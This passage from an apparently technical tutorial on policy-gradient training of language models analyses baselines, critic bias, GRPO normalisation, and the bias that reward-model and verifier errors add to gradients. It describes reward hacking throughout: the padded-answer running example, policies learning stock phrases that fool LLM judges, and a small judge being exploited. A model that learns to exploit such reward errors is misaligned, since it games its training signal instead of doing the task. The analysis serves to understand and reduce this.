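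That experience may not carry over to language models, whose reward usually arrives only at the end. Suppose that in the three-answer example the first token determines which answer follows, and each answer then runs for another 100 tokens. The critic is right about the plain and thorough answers, but it has seen so few padded ones that it predicts 0.5 at every token of them, although the reward model will give 2.0. The surprise of 1.5 comes on the last token. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, it reaches the first token with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. The update therefore treats the first token as if the padded answer had earned 0.51, and the expected change in that token's logit is −0.003 instead of +0.027.

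For early tokens in a long answer, $\lambda = 0.95$ is close to pure bootstrapping. In this case, the critic has not yet learned to predict the reward model's mistaken score, so the mistake has little effect on the advantages of those tokens. But the critic is training on proxy returns. Once it learns to predict 2.0 for a padded opening, policy updates will again make that opening more likely.

Pan and colleagues tested how critic bias affects training on mathematics problems. They trained a critic on stored answers, then compared putting its advantage estimates directly into the update with using them only to reduce variance, which leaves the update unbiased. The direct version did better at first, but it slowed down while the unbiased version kept improving, because the critic's good initial predictions were not enough once the policy had changed.

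### Three errors with different costs

| Network and its role | Cost of its errors | What reduces the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Critic as baseline only | Variance | More samples or a better critic |
| Critic in the target | Bias relative to the proxy gradient | A better critic, or a larger $\lambda$ |
| Reward model | Bias relative to the true gradient | A better reward model or true labels |

In the example, a baseline critic that predicts 1.67 instead of 0.67 raises the variance from 0.065 to 0.27, but the estimate still averages to the proxy gradient. When the critic is part of the target, its error on padded answers moves the average estimate for that logit from +0.027 to −0.003, and more samples don't correct the shift. The reward model's error moves the same component from −0.013 in the true gradient to +0.027.

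The reward model supplies both the observed returns and the critic's training targets. Changing $\lambda$ shifts weight between proxy rewards and predictions of proxy rewards, so no setting brings in the true reward. A critic trained on true rewards would not help either if it served only as a baseline. Subtracting 0.63 instead of 0.67 leaves the average gradient estimate equal to the proxy gradient and slightly raises the variance.

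A better critic may fix a noisy training run, but it probably won't help if the run is smooth and the answers are getting worse.

### Group means and standard deviations

RLOO and GRPO avoid the critic by drawing several answers to each prompt. RLOO's baseline meets the condition in the proof exactly, because the mean reward of the other answers does not involve the answer being scored. GRPO's group mean does involve it. For a group of $N$ answers with mean reward $\bar r$, and with $\bar r_{-i}$ the mean of all the others,

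$$r_i - \bar r = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)\big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big)$$

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantages are RLOO's multiplied by a constant. The expected update therefore has the same direction but is 25% smaller for groups of four and about 6% smaller for groups of sixteen, which a larger learning rate corrects.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger change. *Shrinking the Variance* credits Liu and colleagues (2025), whose GRPO variant is called Dr. GRPO, with showing that the division biases the objective. It also cites other recent work in support of omitting the division.

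Part of the bias comes from giving extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $q$. The standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so dividing by it multiplies the prompt's gradient by 2 at $q = 0.5$ and by 4.6 at $q = 0.95$. Training therefore maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{q}$ over prompts instead of the average success rate. With a learned reward, a small spread in rewards may be mostly reward error, which the division magnifies.

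GRPO also introduces a bias within a prompt, because it divides by each group's own standard deviation. In the example's proxy gradient, the push on the padded answer's logit is 29% as large as the push on the thorough answer's. With GRPO's advantages, averaged over all possible groups of four, this falls to 11%. Groups that contain a padded answer have widely spread rewards, so the division shrinks their advantages more. It would also shrink the advantage of a rare answer that deserved its high score.

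### Better baselines without a critic

A group of four gives a rough estimate of a prompt's mean reward. Zeng and colleagues improve it by pulling each prompt's mean towards the mean of the whole batch, an idea from James and Stein's work in statistics on estimating many means at once. Their baseline for answer $j$ to prompt $i$ is

$$b_i^j = (1-c)\,\hat\mu_i^{-j} + c\,\hat\mu_{-i}$$

where $\hat\mu_i^{-j}$ is the mean reward of the prompt's other answers and $\hat\mu_{-i}$ is the mean over the other prompts. Both leave out the answer being scored, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. With $n$ prompts and $m$ answers to each, the best coefficient is

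$$c = \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{v}{v + u}$$

Here $u$ is the variance of the true means across prompts, and $v$ is the average reward variance within a prompt divided by $m-1$. With 64 prompts, four answers per prompt, a within-prompt variance of 0.2 and a between-prompt variance of 0.05, $c$ is about 0.56, so the baseline gives slightly more weight to the batch than to the prompt itself.

Compared with RLOO, this reduced gradient variance by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% in four training runs. Accuracy improved less. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% with two, four and eight answers per prompt. Each score was 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points above the next-best baseline.

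The same paper also tries the method with a learned reward, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 700,000 preference pairs. Win rates rose from 55.3% to 56.7% on one benchmark, from 5.6% to 7.4% on another, and from 20.2% to 23.4% on a creative-writing test. These results suggest that the variance reduction carries over to learned rewards, but the win rates do not measure whether the policy exploits the reward model less.

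*BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and samples only one answer per prompt during training. The baseline for each prompt is a weighted sum of the rewards on the other prompts in the batch, with more weight on prompts whose rewards vary less. To set the weights, the method uses a rough value for every prompt, estimated before training from answers sampled from the starting policy. Its value estimates had 69% less mean squared error than those of REINFORCE++, which uses a single average for the whole batch, and less error than GRPO's with eight answers per prompt. The method tunes a calibration parameter on the current batch's rewards, so each baseline depends a little on the reward it is meant to exclude, which can slightly bias the gradient estimate.

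Other designs approximate the optimal baseline by replacing the gradient's length with a quantity that is easier to compute. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the squared length of the score function grows in proportion to the number of tokens, which makes the baseline a mean reward weighted by token count. The method performed about as well as GRPO, scoring 68.5% against 68.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 50.0% against 50.2% on AIME 2025. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because the paper's version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the new method does not.

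In small groups, length weighting shrinks the advantages of long answers more than those of short ones if each answer's own reward is part of the weighted mean. Including that reward multiplies the answer's advantage by one minus its share of the group's tokens. With a plain mean, this factor is the same for every answer, so it only amounts to a change of learning rate.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found that the assumption about length fails in practice. Answers of the same length differed widely in the squared length of their gradients, and within a group the longer answers tended to have smaller ones. They use the model's output probabilities instead. For a token with probability $\pi(y_t)$, the squared gradient with respect to the logits is $1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, the same formula as in the three-answer example. Adding these up to token $t$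 gives a weight $W_t$, and the baseline at that token is

$$B_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G_t W_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]}$$

where $G_t$ is the return from token $t$ onward. The baseline changes along the answer even if all the reward arrives at the end, because the weights change.

This method performed about as well with groups of four as with groups of 32, while using 66% fewer tokens on mathematics problems and 68% fewer on problems where the model could run code. In the main comparison, which used groups of 16, it scored 30.3% on AIME 2025, against 25.3% for GRPO and 24.4% for RLOO. One optimal baseline per prompt reached 30.1%, so most of that gain did not need token-level baselines. Token-level baselines mattered more with code execution, where they scored 28.1% against 21.2% for one baseline per prompt. These are the best scores reached at any point in training, which favours methods whose scores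 fluctuate.

### Baselines that depend on the action

A baseline that depends on the sampled action biases the estimate, but a second term can put back what it removes on average. With a baseline $\phi(s,a)$, the estimate becomes

$$\big(\hat A - \phi(s,a)\big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \sum_{a'} \phi(s,a')\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)$$

In the three-answer example, suppose we use the reward as $\hat A$. Setting $\phi$ equal to the proxy rewards makes the first term zero, so every draw gives the exact proxy gradient, with zero variance. Setting $\phi$ to the true rewards instead makes the second term equal to the true gradient, but each padded draw contributes the reward error of 2.0 through the first term, so the average is still the proxy gradient. Correcting the reward with true labels requires a different construction that changes the target.

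Several papers in 2017 and 2018 reported large gains from action-dependent baselines on robot-control tasks. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of the gradient estimate into the parts due to which states come up, which action the policy draws in a state, and what happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part due to the choice of action. With observed returns, an ordinary baseline had already made that part small compared with the part due to what happens afterwards. With generalized advantage estimation there was more to gain in principle, but learned action-dependent baselines gave about the same variance as learned ordinary ones.

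Tucker and colleagues then read the earlier papers' code to find out where the gains came from. The code for one method, Q-Prop, divided the first term of the estimate, but not the correction term, by a standard deviation, which biased the gradient. When they divided both terms, Q-Prop did no better than the standard algorithm it was meant to improve. Another paper reported variance reductions of up to a millionfold, but its value function was poorly fitted, and adding an ordinary baseline reduced the variance by a similar amount.

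That second paper also fitted its baseline to the current batch before using it on the same batch. This biases the gradient because the baseline then depends on the sampled actions, and a flexible enough network could memorise the returns, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. The biased version still did best on one of the two tasks, but it was unstable on the other. A third method's gains on control tasks disappeared after Tucker and colleagues fixed errors in the code. They got a more reliable improvement by giving the value function information about the time left in the episode.

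So it's worth checking whether a reported gain remains when the comparison is with a well-fitted ordinary baseline, and whether the code computes the estimator in the paper. If the code uses a biased shortcut instead, it may still work well, but a proof that the paper's estimator is unbiased doesn't explain why.

Pan and colleagues try to remove the noise from later actions too. Their critic estimates both a value and an advantage for every possible token, with the advantages in each state forced to average to zero under the policy. For the first token, with no discount, the estimate is

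$$\Big(G - \hat V(s_0) - \sum_t \hat A(s_t,a_t)\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_0 \mid s_0) + \sum_a \hat A(s_0,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_0)$$

Each later token's advantage averages to zero given everything before that token, so subtracting these advantages adds no bias. If the critic is exact and each token fully determines the next state, the bracketed term is zero and the noise from sampling tokens disappears.

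Real critics achieve only part of the possible variance reduction. An ordinary value baseline cut the variance by about 30% compared with plain REINFORCE. The advantage terms cut it further for models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, but not for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the critic made extreme errors in a few states. After 100 policy updates, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 78.5% on MATH500 and 13.1% on AIME 2025, while Dr. GRPO scored 80.3% and 10.6% after about 6,000 updates. However, the critic had 8 billion parameters and was trained beforehand on about 8.2 million stored answers, so the count of policy updates leaves out much of the computation.

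All of these methods reduce variance around the gradient of the supplied reward. In the three-answer example, the squared distance between the proxy and true gradients is about 0.0024. Averaging 15 independent draws with the optimal baseline brings the variance below that distance. Without a baseline, this takes about 170 draws. Once the variance is below that distance, most of the error relative to the true gradient comes from the reward model, and a better baseline can't reduce that error.

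### Equal variance, different learning

Two baselines can give gradient estimates with the same mean and variance and still lead to different policies. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compares baselines an equal distance above and below the minimum-variance baseline, which give the same variance. In the three-answer example, 0.43 and 1.43 are such a pair, each with a variance of about 0.14. The lower baseline makes any answer the policy draws more likely, including the plain one, while the higher baseline makes a drawn answer less likely unless it is the padded one.

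Chung and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour committal, because the policy reinforces whatever it happens to try and soon tries little else. In their main experiment, the policy chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and it strongly favoured the worst at the start. They trained it with natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to account for how much it changes the policy's probabilities. Some runs settled permanently on the second-best action when the baseline was 0.5 below the optimum, but all 15 runs ended at the best action when it was 0.5 above.

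Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline got stuck as well. Chung and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability in a three-action problem where another baseline, with higher variance, reaches the best action with probability one. The value function also succeeded in every run in their plots, although its variance was not the lowest. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) concludes that the value baseline helps natural policy gradient by making updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance.

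These failures depend on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient divides by the probability of the sampled action, so its steps can become arbitrarily large as the policy becomes more deterministic. Ordinary policy gradient keeps the variance bounded. Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for it in a two-action problem, though they also saw committal behaviour with it in experiments. It is unclear how much this matters for PPO or GRPO on a language model, since both limit their step sizes in other ways.

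A developer should therefore watch how quickly the policy loses variety, as well as how noisy the gradient is. A higher baseline may keep the policy exploring for longer, but the "best" action in these results is the one with the highest supplied reward, which is the padded answer in the three-answer example.

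## Work out the bias that reward error adds

In the three-answer example, the squared distance between the proxy and true gradients is 0.0024 because the reward error varies between answers. If the reward model had overrated all three answers by the same amount, however large, there would be no bias.

### Only errors that vary between answers matter

Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true reward, $\tilde r(x,y)$ the proxy reward and $\varepsilon(x,y) = \tilde r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ the reward error. Both gradients are averages over the policy's own answers, so their difference is

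$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r^*\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

The score function has mean zero for every prompt. We can therefore subtract the prompt's mean error, $\bar\varepsilon(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\varepsilon(x,y)]$, without changing the result:

$$\text{gradient bias} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\varepsilon(x,y) - \bar\varepsilon(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

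Each component of the bias is the covariance, across answers to the same prompt, between the reward error and the corresponding component of the score function. For the three-answer policy, component $i$ is $p_i(\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon)$. The mean error is 0.04, so the bias is (−0.028, −0.011, +0.039). The reward model scores the plain and thorough answers correctly, but the bias still lowers their logits because the overrated padded answer raises the mean that training compares them with.

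If the error depends only on the prompt, $\varepsilon - \bar\varepsilon$ is zero and so is the bias, for the same reason that a baseline that depends only on the prompt adds no bias. The per-prompt constant that comparison data leave undetermined in a Bradley-Terry reward therefore doesn't change the expected gradient. The constant can still add variance if the baseline is an average over the whole batch, because subtracting that average doesn't remove each prompt's own offset.

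Errors in the scale of the reward do not cancel. If the reward model makes every difference in reward between answers to a prompt 50% too large, the bias is half the true gradient for that prompt. The prompt's gradient still points in the right direction, but it has 1.5 times the weight it should in the batch.

In a real language model, all prompts share the same parameters, so the biases from different prompts add up as vectors. Biases from unrelated reward errors partly cancel. If the reward model consistently overrates long answers, however, the biases accumulate because they push the parameters in much the same direction on every prompt.

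### Variance shrinks with more samples and bias does not

Suppose $\hat g_n$ averages $n$ independent single-answer estimates, each with mean $\tilde g$ (the proxy gradient) and variance $V$. Its expected squared distance from the true gradient $g^*$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g_n - g^*\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\hat g_n - \tilde g\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g_n - \tilde g]\cdot(\tilde g - g^*) + \|\tilde g - g^*\|^2$$

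The middle term is zero because $\hat g_n$ averages to $\tilde g$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g_n - g^*\|^2 = \frac{V}{n} + \|\text{gradient bias}\|^2$$

With the mean proxy reward as the baseline, $V$ is about 0.065 in the example.

| Answers sampled | Variance part | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0649 | 0.0024 | 0.0673 |
| 27 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.0048 |
| 100 | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.0031 |
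| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |

The first 27 answers remove 93% of the error. Going from 100 answers to 1,000 removes less than a fifth of the remaining error. Switching to the optimal baseline at 100 answers lowers the mean squared error only from 0.0031 to 0.0028. Even with unlimited answers, the estimate would miss the true gradient by 0.049, about 36% of that gradient's length.

The same split holds for episodes with many steps. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) adds a fixed bias to the reward at each step and shows that averaging more trajectories reduces the variance of the REINFORCE gradient estimate but not its bias. The estimate stays biased unless the gradient of the expected total reward bias is zero.

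Squared bias measures how far a gradient is from the true one, so a larger squared bias isn't always more harmful. Suppose the reward model scored the padded answer correctly but gave the plain answer 0.2 instead of 0.5. The squared bias would be 0.0074, three times as large as before. Yet a small step along this biased gradient would raise the expected true reward 61% more than a step along the true gradient at the same learning rate, because the error pushes the policy harder away from the mediocre plain answer.

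*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for such cases. An answer whose proxy reward is below the policy's initial mean proxy reward generally does not gain probability, so a wrong score in that range usually does no damage. The exception is an answer with the highest possible true reward, because training should make that answer more likely. The analysis assumes very small steps and answer features that roughly match the rewards, so that raising one answer's probability doesn't also raise that of a badly scored one. The padded answer's score of 2.0 is far above the mean of 0.67, so the rule does not show that its error is harmless.

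### Random flips of a binary reward

Developers of reasoning models often use a simpler proxy reward than a preference score. A verifier, such as a program that compares final answers or runs tests, gives 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. Training on this reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Verifiers make mistakes too, accepting some wrong answers (false positives) and rejecting some correct ones (false negatives).

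*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on verifier noise, calls an error random if, given whether the answer is correct, the error doesn't depend on the prompt or the answer. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

On a graded score, random error that averages to zero for every answer adds variance to the gradient estimate but no bias. In the three-answer example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise the single-draw variance from 0.065 to 0.173. The bias from the padded answer would then make up half the error in the gradient estimate at about 71 answers instead of 27.

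A binary reward is different because it can only be wrong in one direction at a time. The verifier can only underrate a correct answer and only overrate a wrong one, so the errors don't average to zero. Let $\rho_+$ be the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) and $\rho_-$ the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers rejected). A wrong answer earns $\rho_+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\rho_-$, so

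$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid x,y] = \rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\, r^*(x,y)$$

The expected reward error is therefore $\rho_+ - (\rho_+ + \rho_-)\,r^*$. The constant $\rho_+$ cancels, and the rest contributes $-(\rho_+ + \rho_-)$ times the true gradient. Adding this bias to the true gradient gives

$$\nabla \tilde J = (1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-)\, \nabla J^*$$

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the expected gradient has exactly the same direction as the true gradient but 70% of its length. *Checking the Checkers* identifies this scaling factor as Youden's index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The factor is zero when the verifier's verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative when the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one. If the error rates differ between prompts, so does the factor, and prompts that are hard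 to check get less weight in the gradient.

Reward error shrinks the reward's contribution to the gradient but not the KL penalty's, so a larger learning rate does not correct the bias. Suppose the starting policy solves a problem 20% of the time and the penalty has a weight $\beta$ of 0.5. With a clean reward, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty solves the problem 65% of the time. With the reward signal at 70% strength, that success rate falls to 50%. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a similar result for GRPO, in which random flips strictly lower the success rate at which training settles. The loss is negligible when the penalty is small. At $\beta = 0.001$, a common value, both policies in this example would solve the problem practically every time.

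GRPO adds a distortion because it divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues show that random flips multiply its gradient on a prompt by

$$(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and noisy rewards over the policy's answers. At the same 10% and 20% error rates, this factor is 0.70 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, but only 0.36 for one that it solves 95% of the time, where flips create most of the spread. Without noise, GRPO gives the easier prompt about 2.3 times as much weight as the other. The flips reduce this to about 1.2 times.

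### Correcting for known flip rates

If the rates are known, the formula for the expected reward can be inverted:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_+}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. A correct answer then averages $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$ and a wrong one averages 0, so the corrected reward is unbiased. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the backward correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They and El Mansouri and colleagues point out that it has no effect in standard GRPO, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation removes both changes.

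El Mansouri and colleagues therefore apply it either to Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, or to a version of GRPO that divides by an estimate of the true reward's standard deviation. They measured the flip rates on a fifth of the training problems, using correct answers and copies they had spoiled by changing numbers or adding bugs. They then used each reward model's thresholded score as a binary reward for Dr. GRPO.

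| Task | Policy | Reward model | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy uncorrected | Accuracy corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 2% | 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 2% | 39% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
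| Code | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Code | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The gains reach 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in code, but it is unclear how much of them comes from removing bias. When every prompt uses the same pair of rates, the correction multiplies all of Dr. GRPO's advantages by the same number, which is 1.7 for AceMath-7B. The corrected run is equivalent to an uncorrected one with a learning rate 1.7 times as high and a KL penalty 0.59 times as large. An uncorrected run with those settings would be a natural comparison.

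If the flips were random, AceMath-7B should be the better reward for mathematics, since its factor is 0.59 and the other model's is 0.46. But both policies did worse with AceMath-7B before correction, which is another reason for caution. Its mistakes may be systematic, or they may differ between the policies' own answers and deliberately spoiled ones.

The GRPO runs also give a rough idea of how noisy these comparisons are. By the algebra, correcting the reward without changing the divisor should leave GRPO unchanged. Yet accuracy went from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. Some of the gains in the table are smaller than that 3.7-point drop.

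In experiments with artificial flips, where the rates were known exactly, the harm from noise varied a lot between models. At the 10% and 20% rates, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 39.5% on a mathematics benchmark, and the correction brought it back to 45.2%. Llama-3.2-3B lost less than two points before correction. On an easier benchmark, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with clean rewards. Removing bias can't explain a score higher than the one from clean rewards, and El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as a regulariser.

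Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. It replaces the advantage with $\tilde r - (1-\rho_-)$, so at a false-negative rate of 20% an accepted answer gets +0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. But $1-\rho_-$ is a constant baseline, so the expected gradient is the same as with the uncorrected noisy reward. Under random flips, that gradient already has the right direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the constant has no effect on average and matters only through finite batches, clipping, the KL penalty and similar implementation details.

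The forward correction still did well in practice. Cai and colleagues trained four models with a rule-based checker and had a small language model recheck a random tenth of the answers the checker rejected. They also used the rechecks to keep a running estimate of the checker's false-negative rate. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 31.6% with the checker alone, 30.1% with rechecking, and 33.7% with rechecking and the forward correction. The order was the same for two of the other three models. Rechecking alone therefore did not reliably help, possibly because the language model also accepted wrong answers.

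All four models did worse when a language-model judge replaced the checker. Llama-3.2-3B ended at 8.7%, below the 12.6% it scored before training. Under purely random flips with a positive factor, training should not make a model worse on average.

### How much resampled noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added noise to GRPO training on short Python problems. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests the program passes. In the main experiment, they chose each group of 16 answers with probability $p$ and inverted every test result in the chosen groups.

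Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If $A$ is the vector of clean advantages, the expected vector is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

This is the random-flip factor with both error rates equal to $p$. Whole-group flips avoid GRPO's extra distortion because a reversed group has the same standard deviation as the original. At 20% noise, the expected advantages are 60% of their noise-free size. These runs had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved. The results below are for Qwen3 8B, averaged over two late evaluations and three to six runs per setting.

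| Groups inverted | Mean validation reward | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The measured loss stays within one point up to 20% noise, but the intervals are consistent with losses of three or four points. They reflect only differences between training runs on the same 90 validation problems, not the uncertainty from having so few problems. At 50% noise, the test results carry no information on average, yet the best scores during training averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 for the untrained model. The runs kept an uncorrupted penalty for answers without a code block, so the policy could still learn to format its answers.

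The form of the noise mattered as well as the rate. At 10%, inverting whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, against 0.900 for clean training. Inverting the results of individual answers gave 0.864, and inverting individual tests gave 0.854, with two runs each. An answer's expected reward is the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from how the noise affects the ranking of answers within a group. Independent flips scramble that ranking, while whole-group noise either preserves it or reverses it.

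Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's validation reward peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, validation reward peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones.

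This pattern fits exploitation, though Plesner and colleagues do not claim to have shown it. There was one run per judge, the two judges differ in both the rate and the kind of their mistakes, and each judge scored the answers of a different policy. Still, using the smaller judge lowered performance by about 20 points, far more than any whole-group flip rate up to 40% did.

### An error that recurs is not noise

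In the controlled experiments, Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a prompt came up. A wrong answer that got a high score once would probably get a low one the next time, so the mistakes averaged out. A systematic error doesn't average out, because it gives the same kind of answer the same wrong score every time.

In a binary version of the three-answer example, two verifiers with the same error rates can have quite different expected gradients. Suppose only the thorough answer is correct. One verifier accepts 2.8% of wrong answers at random. The other accepts every padded answer and no plain ones. Padded answers are 2.8% of the policy's wrong answers, so both verifiers have a false-positive rate of 2.8% and no false negatives.

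| | Plain | Thorough | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −0.196 | +0.202 | −0.006 |
| Random false positives | −0.191 | +0.196 | −0.005 |
| Padded answers always accepted | −0.210 | +0.196 | +0.014 |

Random mistakes shorten the gradient by 2.8%. Systematic mistakes reverse the gradient's effect on the probability of the padded answer, and their squared bias is ten times that of random mistakes. Counting mistakes on a sample of the policy's answers would give the same error rate for both verifiers.

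Cai and colleagues describe the difference in terms close to the gradient-bias identity. If the verifier's mistakes depend on more than correctness, the expected update gains a term, the covariance between the verdict and the score function among equally correct answers. For the second verifier, this covariance comes from the wrong answers, because the verifier accepts the padded ones and rejects the plain ones. Correcting for the overall flip rate doesn't remove this term, because the correction would multiply the whole gradient by 1.03, including the push towards padding.

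Real verifiers make errors like this. Cai and colleagues cite work in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that started with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A policy can learn to start with such a phrase on any problem, so the covariance is large and has the same sign across prompts.

They also tested both corrections on errors that depended on the answer's format. The false-positive rate was 20% throughout, while the false-negative rate was 5% for standard formats and 45% for risky ones, such as decimals. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

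This result is weaker evidence than it seems that simple corrections can handle systematic error. Even in a risky format, a correct answer earned 0.55 on average and a wrong one 0.20, so the verifier still favoured correct answers. The corrections assumed constant error rates, so they couldn't undo the dependence on format. To use them, Cai and colleagues also had to switch off GRPO's division of advantages by the group's standard deviation, and the improvement may come partly or wholly from that change.

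*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies systematic errors using verifiers that consistently give the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, training slowed, stopped improving too early or collapsed. The paper therefore recommends describing the pattern of a verifier's errors instead of relying on overall error rates.

A frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so all its errors recur. But an error limited to one exact wording still behaves like noise, because the policy rarely produces that wording again and such errors mostly cancel across different answers. The damaging errors are shared by many answers that the policy can learn to produce as a group, such as long or confident ones.

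When a judge samples its verdicts, averaging several verdicts on the same response reduces the random part of the error. If the judge tends to overrate padding, the average score for a padded response will still be too high, and more consistently so than a single verdict.

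## Predict how the bias grows as the policy trains

The squared bias of 0.0024 applies to the starting policy, which pads only 2% of its answers. Training on the proxy reward raises that share, and the bias grows with it. The three-answer policy is simple enough that a formula can describe the whole training run and show when and why the true reward stops rising.

### A training run with a formula

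Natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For the tabular softmax policy, this matrix $F$ has $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ everywhere else. Multiplying $F$ by the vector of proxy rewards gives

$$(F\tilde r)_i = p_i \tilde r_i - p_i \sum_j p_j \tilde r_j = p_i(\tilde r_i - \bar r)$$

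The right-hand side is the proxy gradient, so undoing the multiplication by $F$ recovers the proxy rewards themselves. (Strictly, it recovers them up to a constant, because adding the same number to every logit leaves a softmax policy unchanged.)

If the steps are small enough for training to behave like a continuous flow, each logit rises at a rate equal to its answer's proxy reward. After training time $t$, which counts the accumulated step size, the probabilities are

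$$p_i(t) = \frac{p_i(0)\, e^{t \tilde r_i}}{Z(t)}, \qquad Z(t) = \sum_j p_j(0)\, e^{t \tilde r_j}$$

The same policy solves a different problem. Suppose a developer maximises expected proxy reward minus a KL penalty of weight $1/t$. Solving the formula above for $\tilde r_i$ and substituting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] - \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, p(0)\big) = \frac{1}{t}\log Z(t) - \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, p(t)\big)$$

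The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = p(t)$. In this setting, stopping an unpenalised run at time $t$ and training a penalised run to convergence give the same policy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this optimum as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

For the three-answer example, the formula gives the following path. The variance is for one draw with the mean proxy reward as the baseline.

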